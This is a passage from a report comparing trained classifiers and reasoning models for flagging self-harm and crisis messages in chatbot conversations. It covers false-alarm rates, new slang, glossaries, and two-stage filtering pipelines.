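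Using the false-alarm rate from the machine-written set, Nelson and colleagues estimate that about 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct if 2% of messages were crises. With the rate from the human-written set, about 12% would be correct. If only 0.05% of messages were crises, which is OpenAI's estimate, about one flag in 290 would be correct at that same rate.

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model worked better than giving written instructions to a large one, the reverse of what the Verily results might suggest. MindGuard is a pair of classifiers from the health company Sword Health, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 5,812 user messages from machine-written therapy conversations. For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled each message as safe, a self-harm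 risk or a risk to others. The table shows how many safe messages each classifier would flag with its threshold set to reach a given recall.

| Classifier | False alarms at 90% recall | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 93.1% |

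At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard would raise about 34 false alarms among the roughly 1,090 safe messages in the test, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard would raise about 92. This difference is uncertain because only about 42 messages were unsafe, and only about 20 of those concerned self-harm. The test also reflects Sword Health's definitions. The company's training data labels passive suicidal thoughts as safe when the person has strong reasons for living, but other services would want to flag such thoughts.

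The scoring method may have put the gpt-oss-safeguard models at a disadvantage. Farinhas and colleagues scored each message by the probability that a model gave to the word "unsafe" in its answer. A model that has reasoned that a message is safe may give "unsafe" a probability close to zero. If it wrongly clears more than 10% of the unsafe messages, the threshold has to drop almost to zero before recall reaches 90%, and then nearly every message is flagged as unsafe. This might explain the smaller model's 82%, but its judgements may also have been poor.

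The team also tested whole systems in simulated conversations that gradually turned into a crisis. Without a filter, a chatbot based on the language model GLM-4.6 continued as normal in 25.1% of them. The smaller MindGuard cut this to 7.6%, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard to about 14%. But GLM-4.6 had also written the patients' side of MindGuard's training conversations, labelled them and judged the results of this test. MindGuard may therefore have learned GLM-4.6's criteria for a crisis as well as the psychologists'.

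OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for new or changing harms and for cases with few examples. New slang fits that description, but the models may not interpret it correctly even if they can apply a new policy.

### Comparison with regular updating

No published study appears to have run a regularly updated classifier and a reasoning model on the same crisis messages over time. Song and colleagues and the MindGuard team each tested trained classifiers and language models on the same data, but neither updated a classifier or introduced new slang. The closest evidence on new words comes from the earlier Chinese toxicity study by Cui and colleagues, in which training and web search each improved detection of insults that were new to the original model.

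A calculation can show what such a comparison would need to measure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a classifier catches 50% of at-risk messages containing a new term before an update and 90% afterwards, while a reasoning model catches 70% (an invented figure) from context alone and 90% once its glossary includes the term. The table gives each system's average recall over the life of the term, assuming people use it at a constant rate.

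| Approach | Three-month term | Twelve-month term |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, updated after 2.5 months | 57% | 82% |
| Reasoning model, no glossary | 70% | 70% |
| Classifier, updated after half a month | 83% | 88% |
| Reasoning model, glossary entry after half a month | 87% | 89% |

Under these assumptions, reasoning alone does better than the slow update for terms that last less than five months and worse for terms that last longer. Most of the difference comes from speed. Cutting the classifier's delay to half a month adds 26 points for the short-lived term, and switching to a reasoning model with the same delay adds only four more. If most messages were as short as "properly dralled again tonight", the 70% would be far too high.

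In both tests that compared them on the same data, trained classifiers raised fewer false alarms than reasoning models, but the language was close to what the classifiers had learned. Reasoning models should do better on jokes that contain old crisis words, because they can consider the surrounding messages. Carpenter and colleagues found that language models were far more precise than a word list at detecting opioid slang. An encoder that receives the whole conversation also has some of the advantage of context.

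A developer can change a policy or glossary in a day. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. The new version still needs testing, because the GPT-5 results show how much changing the instructions can alter recall.

Reasoning takes much more computing per message. With a 2,000-word policy and a 20-word message, the model must process about 100 times as much text as the user wrote, and then produce its reasoning. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning. *From Utterances to Networks*, discussed below, considered only small open models because of the cost of analysing about 100 million Reddit comments.

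A service that, for privacy reasons, can't send messages to another company has to run a model on its own computers, and may only be able to afford a small one. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard is small enough for such a service to run, but it did very badly in the MindGuard test. A model's written reasoning also repeats what the user disclosed, so the service has another sensitive record to protect.

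A language model can label the same message differently from one run to the next, whereas an encoder classifier's score changes only by tiny numerical differences. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran each of their three models three times, agreement between runs ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. On the larger set of about 2,000 messages, two runs of GPT-4o-mini gave the same label 96.4% of the time. Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the variation but multiplies the cost. The provider of an online model may also replace it with a new version, and the service then has to test recall again.

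### Models that are out of date themselves

A reasoning model, like a classifier, stops learning new words when its training ends. Training data that ends in January cannot include a term that teenagers invent in March. If the term is an old word with a new meaning, the model may confidently apply the old meaning without considering another. Developers often release new general models, which helps with widely used slang, but a small community's code may never appear in the training data.

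People usually suggest using a glossary or a web search to supply the missing meaning. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) describes a system that uses glossaries to interpret slang on Reddit. A simple search first finds comments that contain a term from the forum's glossary. A language model then receives the comment and the whole glossary and identifies which terms are used in their slang sense. The models sometimes listed terms that were not in the comment, so the researchers ran another search to remove them.

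The model's decision matters because slang often consists of ordinary words. When Denitto and Savoldi searched Urban Dictionary examples for terms on their list, 58% of the 3,184 sentences they found used the term in an unrelated sense. "Tea", for example, usually meant the drink. A crisis glossary would have the same problem, and a model that relied on it too heavily would flag harmless uses.

A glossary also relies on people to notice new terms and judge how much risk they imply, as retraining a classifier does. Search avoids some of this work, but the problems with private codes and privacy described earlier remain.

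### Combining a fast classifier with a reasoning model

Because reasoning takes so much computation, services tend to use it only after a step that takes less. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, and Safety Reasoner then examines what they select. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, so a chatbot's reply may go out before the judgement is ready. In a typical design, the fast classifier clears messages with very low scores and flags those with very high ones. The reasoning model judges the rest, and people review cases that could lead to a serious step, such as contacting a parent.

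This arrangement fails when the fast classifier gives a very low score to a message from someone at risk. Suppose it clears every message that scores below 0.2. In the earlier worked example, the message with an unknown expression scored 0.27, so it would go on to the reasoning model. The message whose expression the classifier had learned as harmless scored 0.12, so it would be cleared without reaching the reasoning model, even if that model could interpret the slang correctly.

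Overall recall can't exceed the share of at-risk messages that the first stage passes to the second. If the fast classifier passes on 98% of at-risk messages in standard language and 80% of those in a dialect, and the second stage catches 95% of the at-risk messages it receives, overall recall is 93% for standard language and 76% for the dialect. A perfect second stage would raise the dialect figure only to 80%.

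Song and colleagues' results give some idea of the size of this loss on familiar language. BERT classified about 68% of the Reddit test posts by itself. These included 5,619 suicidal posts, of which it wrongly cleared about 1.4%, or roughly 80. The version with a vote missed about 150 suicidal posts, so around half of its misses never reached a language model. The team sent every DeepSuiMind post to the second stage, so the near-perfect scores on indirect wording don't reflect the risk that BERT would confidently clear a short indirect post.

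Developers can reduce this loss by sending some messages to the second stage whatever their score, such as those that contain a glossary term or many words absent from the training data. The system could also judge the last several messages together, so that distress a person expressed plainly still counts when they switch to coded language hours later. Neither rule would catch an ordinary word with a private meaning in a conversation that otherwise seems cheerful.

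Checking a random sample of low-scoring messages can find people the classifier missed, but it is mainly useful for estimating how many people it misses. If the reasoning model checks 1% of the messages that the classifier cleared, it can find at most about 1% of the people the classifier missed. The developer can still use the wording of the messages it finds to expand the glossary and the next round of training data.

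Reviewers need the original conversation as well as the model's explanation, which may omit a phrase the model could not interpret. For messages in a dialect or in recent slang, at least one reviewer should know the language well. The four experts in the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues agreed only moderately with one another, so a second opinion is worthwhile before a service dismisses a borderline case.
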